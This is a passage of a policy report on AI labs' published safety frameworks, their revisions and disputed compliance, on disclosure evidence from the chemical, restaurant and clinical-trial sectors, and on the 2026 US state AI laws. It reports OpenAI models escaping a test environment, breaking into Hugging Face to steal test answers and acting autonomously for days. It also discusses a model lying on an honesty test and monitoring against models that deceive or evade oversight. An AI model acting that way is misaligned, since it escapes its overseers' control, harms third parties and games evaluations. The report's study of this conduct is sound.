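Readers can avoid the problem if a lab publishes a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, though they still have to judge which edits matter. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for its largest. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while the changelog and version history omitted two.

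### How far to trust these figures

The 75 per cent figure covers only commitments that already existed. The companies also added 173 new ones, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. With these included, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all material changes. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one respect but weakened it in another. Without these mixed changes, the figure falls from 75 to 70 per cent.

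Under the lenient definition, the figures for weakenings and strengthenings are nearly the same, at 33 and 30 per cent. Companies were therefore about equally likely to leave out either kind of change entirely, but they were more likely to be vague about weakenings.

Zhu, the study's sole author, was the only person who classified the changes. Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies studied, did the first round of classification, and Claude models did all the repeat rounds that tested its reliability. On a sample of fifty commitments, two of these models agreed with Zhu about three-quarters of the time on whether a company had identified a change, alluded to it or left it out. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent, but the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64, so the strict rate is safer to quote. Both rates come from just eight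 revisions and exclude the five that Anthropic redlined, which hid no changes.

Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced at the same web address or under the same version label, two of them with material changes. A silent revision doesn't break a promise, because the new text is public and anyone can compare it with the old one, but readers first have to know that the text has changed.

### The promises to the White House

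A company can also leave its promise unchanged and never carry it out. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that 16 companies had done what they promised the Biden administration. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched public information for answers up to the end of 2024.

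The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and 11 companies published no evidence that they protected their models' parameters from theft. Even OpenAI got no credit for reporting its model's limitations, although the commitment on public reporting required it.

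A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight required publication, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements private. Some high scores mean little, because companies that don't make audio or image models automatically got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Wang and colleagues also found some commitments, such as "advancing privacy", so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their answers.

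The study is now mostly of historical interest because it describes models from 2024. The 2024 Seoul commitments were easier to check because each signatory agreed to publish a particular document by a particular date, and eight of the twenty never did. Promises about what a lab will do with a dangerous model are harder to check, and four such promises led to disputes in 2025 and 2026.

### OpenAI and the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

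OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels for hacking ability, High and Critical. For a model at the High level, OpenAI promised "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment". These are protections against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI was already monitoring how the model behaved when staff used it, but the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report, because it did not run in real time and so could not prevent harm.

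The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions on its own. A spokesperson said that substitute tests and the company's own experts had found no such autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

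OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the framework mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the risk that the safeguards address. But the list of required safeguards beside that description has no such condition. The critics' reading and the doubt about it both predate the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary from April 2025, said that High hacking ability was "probably" enough to trigger the safeguards.

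OpenAI's handling of uncertainty is harder to defend. It treated the model as High for hacking because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. It admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy either, but there it took the lack of evidence as a reason to assume that the model was below the relevant level. The same system card reports that US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of work on difficult hacking tasks. This does not show that the model could run an attack without human direction, but it was a good reason for caution.

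### The sequel in July

Five months later, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, broke out of a closed test environment. They used a previously unknown security flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. The models worked on their own for days, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026). Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said such a model "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were.

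Critics also thought the models might have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought a plain reading supported this view but could be disputed. One test for the Critical level is whether a model can find and exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that the flaws in this attack met that description.

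In August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run and use of models with access to tools. It had since extended the monitoring, which took roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. It had also stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold. By then it suspected that Astra, its next model, had reached the Critical level, and it confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

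This was a costly step, and much closer to the published promise than anything OpenAI did in February. Some work on Astra continued under the company's strictest controls, so the halt was not complete. The framework allows work to resume once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI decides what is adequate. Outsiders can see that the company slowed down, but not whether it slowed down as much as it had promised.

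### Google and the Deep Think update

Google has promised to re-evaluate a model whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations applied. When asked again, Google added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, which would mean people used an undocumented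 frontier model for seven days.

That suspicion rests on timing and a jump in scores, and the group that made the accusation is also the source for Google's answers. Google's promise covers any update with a material increase in performance, whether or not the underlying model is new. So it wouldn't help Google much if the jump came from letting the same model reason for longer, which can raise scores a good deal. Google's second answer is stronger. It says it ran the evaluations it had promised to run, but nobody outside could check because it didn't publish them with the update.

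### xAI and the limit on lying

xAI wrote the most precise promise of the four. In the framework it published in August 2025, it undertook to deploy a system only if the system lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. This is a generous limit. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 per cent.

xAI answered that the limit didn't apply, because the model was designed for writing code. The promise, as Zhu quotes it from a later version of the framework, refers to "system deployment" in general and makes no exception for coding models. Gallagher argues that a coding agent needs the limit more than a chatbot does, since it acts on its own and has more opportunity to get out of control. A lying chatbot misleads the person reading its answer, but a coding agent that lies about what it has done can leave hidden faults in software that many people use.

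This is the closest of the four cases to a clear breach. xAI had set a numerical limit, the model scored well above it, and the exception appeared only afterwards. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent, just within the limit. In June 2026 it replaced the limit with a general statement about judging whether risks are acceptable, without publishing an explanation.

### Anthropic and the promise to pause

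In the 2023 first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development or delay new models whenever it could build them but couldn't yet follow the matching safety procedures. Version 2.0 softened this promise in October 2024. If Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". According to Zhu, Anthropic didn't mention this change in its account of the revision. Version 2.2 still contained a promise to pause training if a model needed stronger security that wasn't ready.

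Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, ended the unconditional promise. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it is in the lead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

Gallagher considers this the most important of the four cases because a law requiring companies to follow their frameworks can't stop them from rewriting the frameworks first. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make such commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic said in its announcement that it wanted commitments that were difficult but achievable.

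None of these critics has shown that Anthropic broke the promise to pause while it was in force. The company changed the promise, and it explained this particular change openly. But people wanted a pause commitment mainly for a close race, when a lab is most tempted to cut corners, and the new version doesn't apply in a close race. Anyone who had relied on the old promise, such as an employee who joined because of it, lost that assurance.

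Anthropic was less clear about the rest of the revision. Its account runs to about 14,000 words but doesn't cover 27 of the 86 material changes, even in general terms. One of those changes removed a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might require stronger safeguards. Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits into the separate document it wrote for California's law, but the account doesn't connect those commitments to that document.

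### Why a strict promise can distort the test

Holden Karnofsky explained why Anthropic gave up its binding commitments by describing the pressure on the company to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities. Under those commitments, some findings would have forced it into a commercially devastating slowdown.

A harsher penalty for crossing a threshold may make findings about whether a model has crossed it less reliable. Test results are often ambiguous, and people who would readily accept "we can't rule it out" as grounds for adding a filter may want much stronger evidence before agreeing to a pause.

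The record fits Karnofsky's account reasonably well. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards without proof that the model needed them, because the safeguards were ready. In February 2026 OpenAI was just as cautious about GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability, for which it had prepared protections against misuse. It was much less cautious about the model's autonomy, where a positive finding would have required safeguards that it had not finished building. OpenAI may have reached both judgements honestly, but Karnofsky's account would predict both. OpenAI's decision on Astra is evidence against the account, since it rated the model Critical even though this made further work slower and more expensive. But by then its models had already broken into another company, and it would have struggled to defend a lower rating.

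Karnofsky's argument also suggests that version 3.0 has a benefit, because a lab that doesn't have to stop when it crosses a threshold should find it easier to admit crossing it. So far there is little sign of this at Anthropic. Six months after the change, it decided that its models had not crossed the threshold for automated research, and METR later questioned that decision.

### Were the promises worth anything?

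In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard policies like Anthropic's "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors and suppliers of computing power who fund training runs costing billions won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns. Gallagher quotes the prediction and thinks it has come true. In three of the four cases, the lab released the model anyway and explained afterwards why its promise didn't apply or was already satisfied. In the fourth, the lab changed the promise. No regulator had announced a penalty in any of the four cases.

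But the critics built their cases almost entirely from what the companies had published. The Midas Project could make a specific accusation against OpenAI because OpenAI had listed the safeguards it would use and then admitted in its system card that its monitoring didn't meet that standard. Without those two documents, the group could have said only that the release seemed risky. The accusation against Google is the weakest of the four, largely because Google published so little with its update.

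However, publication exposes only some failures, as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters showed, so the four public disputes can't be used to estimate how often labs break their promises. A lab that has never faced an accusation may be careful, or it may have published too little for anyone to notice a broken commitment.

Public scrutiny may also lead labs to make vaguer promises. Critics could easily catch xAI breaking its commitment because it included a number, which xAI removed less than a year later. Google DeepMind also removed a figure from its threshold for automated research, and Zhu notes that companies repeatedly remove numbers from their thresholds when revising them. They may have had good technical reasons, since tests go out of date quickly. But if criticism is the only consequence of breaking a promise, labs can avoid it most easily by promising less.

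The promises have some value, but labs have kept some kinds much better than others. Most of the big American labs wrote the frameworks, ran the tests and published the cards they had promised, though sometimes late. They were far less dependable when a promise interfered with releasing or training a model. OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is the main exception. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools. That was nine months after the Midas Project complained about missing safeguards for internal use, but the break-in at Hugging Face was probably a bigger reason for the monitoring than the complaint.

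## Does disclosure change what companies do? Evidence from other industries

The first AI safety frameworks date from 2023, so nobody can yet compare labs' conduct over many years with and without disclosure. Researchers have made that kind of comparison for chemical plants, restaurants and drug trials. Their findings are mixed, and when researchers re-examined the most encouraging one, about restaurants, they confirmed only part of it.

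### A voluntary code for chemical companies

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, an environmental and safety programme that all its members had to adopt. According to Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

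Responsible Care had much in common with today's AI safety frameworks. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much a company should cut its pollution. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress every year. The association required no outside checks, and in the programme's first decade it expelled no company for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested two predictions about the programme. Members might improve even without penalties, because they would learn from one another and feel embarrassed to lag behind. Or companies might join for the reputation and change little, which would make careful and careless firms harder to tell apart. The data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared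 each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

The firms that joined the programme were dirtier than others in the same lines of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions across the whole industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could report real progress every year and still fall behind non-members.

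The evidence that members did worse than non-members is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for each firm's permanent characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They also suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it. If so, it did some good that comparing members with non-members would miss.

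King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body through which American nuclear companies inspect one another. The institute twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the threat of a shutdown may not fully explain the institute's better reputation.

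The chemical industry later added some of what its programme lacked. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry as saying, in reply to the research, that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* says that a federal report credited the study with helping to improve Responsible Care. The researchers' criticism seems to have changed the rules, but it depended on data that the industry had not chosen to publish.

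### Pollution figures that companies report themselves

The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, which the US government set up after the Bhopal gas leak. Since 1987, manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees have had to report their releases of listed chemicals if they make or process more than a set amount. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each plant, but the inventory itself sets no limit on emissions.

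James Hamilton's 1995 study *Pollution as News* found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. It is much harder to say how far publication caused the later fall in emissions. Plants also faced ordinary pollution rules, and Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

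Another weakness of the figures is that plants calculate their own. A plant's reported emissions can fall because it pollutes less or because it has changed its method of estimating. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that, for some chemicals, the large drops companies reported did not always match the concentrations in the air. More careful measurement can also raise a company's reported emissions, which King and Lenox acknowledge may partly explain why Responsible Care members looked dirtier.

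AI labs' incident reports have the same problem, since a lab that searches its records thoroughly, as Anthropic eventually did after its models' break-ins, may find more incidents to report than one that doesn't. Regulators could check chemical plants' reports against air monitors, but they have no independent instrument for measuring what a model does inside a lab.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

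In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began giving every restaurant it inspected a card showing an A, B or C, or the numerical score if it was below 70 out of 100. Some cities required restaurants to display the card immediately, while others made display voluntary at first.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared restaurant inspection scores and tax records before and after Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards. Average scores rose from about 75 to 90 between 1996 and 1998, but roughly ten of those points came from changes in the scoring rules. Compulsory cards added about 4.4 points and voluntary ones about 3.3.

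Customers responded too. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its score. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose 5.7 per cent at those with an A and 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell 1 per cent at those with a C. For an average restaurant, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year.

Inspectors may have become more lenient once a B could drive customers away, so higher scores don't prove that kitchens were cleaner. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness, and found that they had fallen by 20 per cent in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. Nearly thirty places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and their advocates often cited this finding.

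Sixteen years later, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that the fall in illness had another likely cause, the end of one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. The outbreak had struck the south of the state, apparently because of contamination at a single egg ranch, and was ending just as the grade cards arrived. Neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants, had almost the same pattern of illness.

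| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (cards introduced in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of southern California, where no county had introduced grades in those years, they found an equally large apparent effect. When they compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbours and corrected a flaw in the statistical model, the effect disappeared.

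In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) accept that the decline was not significant compared with the rest of southern California, though it was pronounced compared with the centre and north. They suggest that the cards may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. That could explain some of the fall after 1998, but the outbreak is the better explanation. Cases in Orange County fell by 18 per cent in 1996, more than a year before the first card, and Ho and colleagues found no significant spillovers when they tested for them.

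Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that customers paid attention to the cards and that restaurants got better scores. But without the hospital result, it is much harder to rule out lenient inspectors as the cause of the better scores, and nobody has shown that fewer people fell ill.

*Digitizing Disclosure*, a later study in San Francisco with the review site Yelp, supports the finding about customers. It found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to others. A prominent warning reduced those intentions by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get a second one. The city already had the scores, but people used them more when they appeared where they were choosing a restaurant.

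### A legal duty without fines

Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of collecting the main data. Clear rules on which trials the law covered took effect ten years later. Sponsors who break the law risk fines of more than $10,000 a day.

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers all 4,209 trials whose results were identifiably due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41 per cent of these trials and for 64 per cent in total. The on-time share had stopped rising more than a year earlier. Companies did better than universities, and sponsors with many trials did far better than those with few. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31 per cent reported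 on time.

DeVito and colleagues think the likely reason is that regulators did not enforce the law. Enforcement has changed little since. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, found no record of a fine in the previous five years. In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, and in October it sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Lawyers who advise sponsors told Al-Faruque that many sponsors don't know they have to report results or forget the deadline, so some of the missing results may be due to carelessness rather than concealment.

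Reporting has been much better when the sponsor wanted something from the regulator. The table also includes the FDA's own count (2026) and two smaller studies, *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* and *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

| Trials | Legal duty to post results | Share with results on the register |
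|---|---|---|
| Behind approved neuropsychiatric drugs, before the 2007 law applied | No | 10% of 101 |
| Behind approved neuropsychiatric drugs, after it applied | Yes | 100% of 41 |
| All identifiable trials due by September 2019 | Yes | 64% |
| Run by 30 UK universities, October 2020 | Almost none | About 10% |
| Trials very likely to fall under the law, FDA count, 2026 | Yes | 70% |

These groups differ in many ways. British universities had less reason to use an American register, and the 41 trials all supported drugs that won approval. Still, an unenforced duty seems to have produced far more disclosure than no duty, though compliance was far from complete. The law may also have led researchers to report trials more honestly in journals. Before it applied, they either didn't publish or misleadingly described 17 of the 29 neuropsychiatric trials without a positive result. Afterwards,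 they did so with one of six, though six trials are too few to prove much.

DeVito and colleagues could name the sponsors that had not reported results because the register lists trials whether or not their results have been reported. No comparable register lists the models that AI labs have trained or the safety tests they have run, so outsiders can count the reports a lab has published but cannot tell what share is missing.

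### Who could make an AI lab change course?

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil set out the best-known account of when disclosure works in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*. They argue that people must be able to use the information when they make a decision, and that their decisions must matter enough to the company for it to notice and respond. Their model case was Los Angeles restaurants, where diners saw the grade at the door and could go elsewhere, and owners saw the effect on the day's takings. Losing the hospital result does not refute their account, but their best example no longer shows that disclosure reduced harm.

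**Customers** of AI labs can respond in this way to faults that hurt them. If agents from one lab cheat on ordinary tasks much more often than another's, a business can switch. The San Francisco results suggest that a short safety rating on the page where developers choose a model would influence them more than another fifty pages in the system card. But the comparison with diners doesn't hold for dangers that fall mainly on other people. Ratings can also distort what companies do. Leslie warned in an article from Stanford GSB (2005) that health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria didn't suit them. A lab could train its models to do well on whichever tests the rating used.

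**Investors** have more influence over a lab than any single customer, and the stock market's reaction to the pollution figures shows that they can respond quickly, but they respond to their own likely losses. If a lab worth $100 billion has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. Shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $100 million. Even with perfect disclosure, they would have a financial reason to care about only 1 per cent of the expected damage. They may care more about lawsuits, new regulation and smaller incidents, which are more likely to cost them money.

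**Staff** are better placed than either group to compare a published document with what happens inside the lab. A lab also depends on a fairly small number of researchers whom rivals would hire, so it has good reason to notice if they object. But many own shares in the company and have signed confidentiality agreements. In 2024 OpenAI released former employees from promises not to criticise it, after reporters revealed that people who refused to sign had risked losing their vested equity. Published commitments probably help most when staff can point to a specific sentence and ask why the company isn't following it.

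Regulators don't need to wait for a market to react. The nuclear and drug cases suggest that disclosure works better when an official controls something the company needs, such as permission to run a reactor or approval to sell a drug. American AI labs generally don't need comparable permission to release a model, so regulators have to rely on fines and public criticism. The clinical trial record shows that the possibility of a fine can achieve little if nobody expects to pay one.

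Insurers could in principle use a lab's documents to set its premiums. American nuclear operators insure one another through a mutual company that considers the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' assessments when it sets premiums, so a poor assessment costs an operator money before anything goes wrong. An insurer could similarly charge a lab less if outside auditors had examined its security. But policies have upper limits, so an insurer, like a shareholder, would bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe. It would also have no record of past catastrophes on which to base the premium.

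### Harms too rare to count

That missing record is also a problem for researchers. Bhopal led to Responsible Care, but King and Lenox measured routine emissions because accidents are too rare to be a good measure of a company's performance. Their study therefore can't show whether the programme made another Bhopal less likely. Members may have become much better at preventing explosions while doing nothing special about everyday pollution, or the reverse.

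Even fairly common harms can be too rare for researchers to tell whether disclosure reduces them. While designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades in the Seattle area, Ho and colleagues found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness varied so much by chance that the trial would have struggled to detect even a 20 per cent reduction.

The difficulty is far greater for AI catastrophes. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, and disclosure would halve it. The chance of ten years without one is about 90 per cent with no disclosure and 95 per cent with it. Governments could therefore learn very little from a decade without a catastrophe about whether their policy had worked, even though it would have halved the expected harm.

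Researchers will have to study events that happen more often, such as agents breaking out of test environments, safeguards failing, or labs taking a long time to fix known flaws. These events are useful to study only if they are related to the catastrophes people fear, and nobody can yet confirm that they are. Most of the data also comes from the labs' own records, and a lab can lower its count by preventing incidents or by not looking for them. An outside body with access to the raw records could tell which had happened, as the air monitors sometimes could for chemical plants.

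## What changes when the law requires disclosure?

Many American sponsors of clinical trials ignored a duty to publish results when they expected no fine. AI labs now have disclosure duties too. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and a similar Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Most large labs already published the main documents these laws require. The laws faced a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

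### What labs must disclose, and to whom

The table's entries for the three states follow the statutes: California's, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The entries for Europe rely mainly on CSIS's comparison of the AI Act and its code of practice. A developer that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did, must comply with the Act another way.

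| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations (single calculations) in training | Same | Same | Over 10²⁵ operations, plus models the regulator designates |
| Developers with full duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same | No revenue threshold |
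| Published | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risk |
| Sent to government | Summaries of risks from internal deployment, normally every three months | Same | Same | Full framework and a report on each model |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
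| Outside checks | Developer discloses whether outsiders took part | Same | Annual independent audit of compliance | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. Under the European limit, the same company could owe up to $300 million. An earlier version of SB 53 set a maximum penalty of $10 million, but legislators lowered it in the final amendments to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

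The framework that California requires companies to publish must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. The report on a new model is due by the day of release. Much of it is trivial, such as the languages the model supports, but large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. A system card can serve as the report. Because the law requires only summaries, a lab could comply with a report far shorter than the cards Anthropic and OpenAI already publish.

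Even SB 53's modest disclosure duty would probably have changed some earlier releases. If the law had been in force when xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, xAI would have had to publish at least a basic report that day. It is harder to say whether the law would have covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose model card Google published late, because Google hasn't disclosed how much computation it used to train the model.

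CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models were above California's threshold as of May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between the European threshold and California's. Anthropic had none of the three but still wrote a framework for the law, so public estimates evidently don't establish which companies have to comply. California's Department of Technology must advise legislators every year on whether to change the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies they cover.

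Internal deployment is where the state laws go furthest beyond companies' earlier promises. The White House commitments of 2023 required a report only when a company released a model publicly. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must also explain how it manages the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must send the state summaries of any assessments of those risks. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but the final law keeps them confidential.

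Labs can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is more explanation than some voluntary reports offer, although a lab might still try to justify many redactions with one general sentence.

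### What the Illinois auditor will check

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) identifies the annual audit as the main way Illinois goes beyond California and New York. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor whatever access it reasonably needs, including to unredacted versions of published documents. To protect secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read those versions on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

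The auditor will report whether the company has substantially complied with the law's disclosure section, describe any material departures and assess its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets the redacted copy, but the statute gives it no automatic right to the redacted passages. An auditor could therefore read passages that the attorney general would have to obtain by other means.

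A company can still pass the audit by following a weak framework, as Gallagher warned. The Act doesn't require the auditor to repeat the company's safety tests, so a clean report won't necessarily mean that anyone has confirmed the results.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement identifying the company, its main owners and its contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. Neither state judges whether a model is safe before accepting the statement. Illinois will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Because the list will name companies rather than models, it won't show how many models a lab has trained without publishing a report.

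California and Illinois protect staff who report serious dangers or violations, which gives officials another way to check what labs publish. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but legislators removed contractors from the bill. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. According to CSIS, New York's legislators dropped similar protections from the RAISE Act.

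### How voluntary practice became law

Legislators took most of the laws' content from the labs. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature noted that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. New York repeated the passage almost word for word. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that the state's final act also borrowed SB 53's size thresholds and its wording on transparency reports.

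According to CSIS, European and American rules developed together, partly because the same people worked on both. Bommasani, for example, helped write the California Report and vice-chaired a group drafting the European code. Proposals that went beyond the labs' existing practice were much harder to enact. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, a requirement that none of the newer state bills includes. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act lost their requirements for outside assessment before becoming law.

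Borrowing from the labs' own practices made the laws easier to pass and obey, but it also carried over the labs' omissions. SB 53 doesn't require labs to disclose information about training data, run any particular test or stay below a set level of risk. Because the law mainly holds each company to its own framework, a company that weakens its framework also weakens its legal duties.

### Could federal law replace the state laws?

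By early December 2026, no federal law had replaced the state laws. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. In December of that year, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration still has to persuade the courts or Congress.

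In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would preempt, or override, existing and future state laws. Supporters of a national law disagree about what labs should do in return. Ball's draft would require disclosures from labs and, in return, temporarily limit some kinds of state law, while Amodei wants compulsory testing. After Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April, the White House briefly considered government review of models before release, but its June order made that review voluntary.

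California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk and the companies covered in nearly the same words, so a lab that complies in New York needs few changes to comply in California. This limits the force of the usual argument for preemption, that companies can't cope with a different law in every state. The audit Illinois requires adds more work, but it may also be the most useful part of the three laws.

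The states have prepared for a federal standard. California can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as its own, and New York can do the same if it receives copies of the reports. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if the substitute also requires equivalent independent audits. Congress could override that condition. A national version of SB 53 would then require some disclosure in every state, but Illinois would lose its audit requirement.

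SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. Several leading labs have defence contracts, so this exception could matter even if Congress never acts.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

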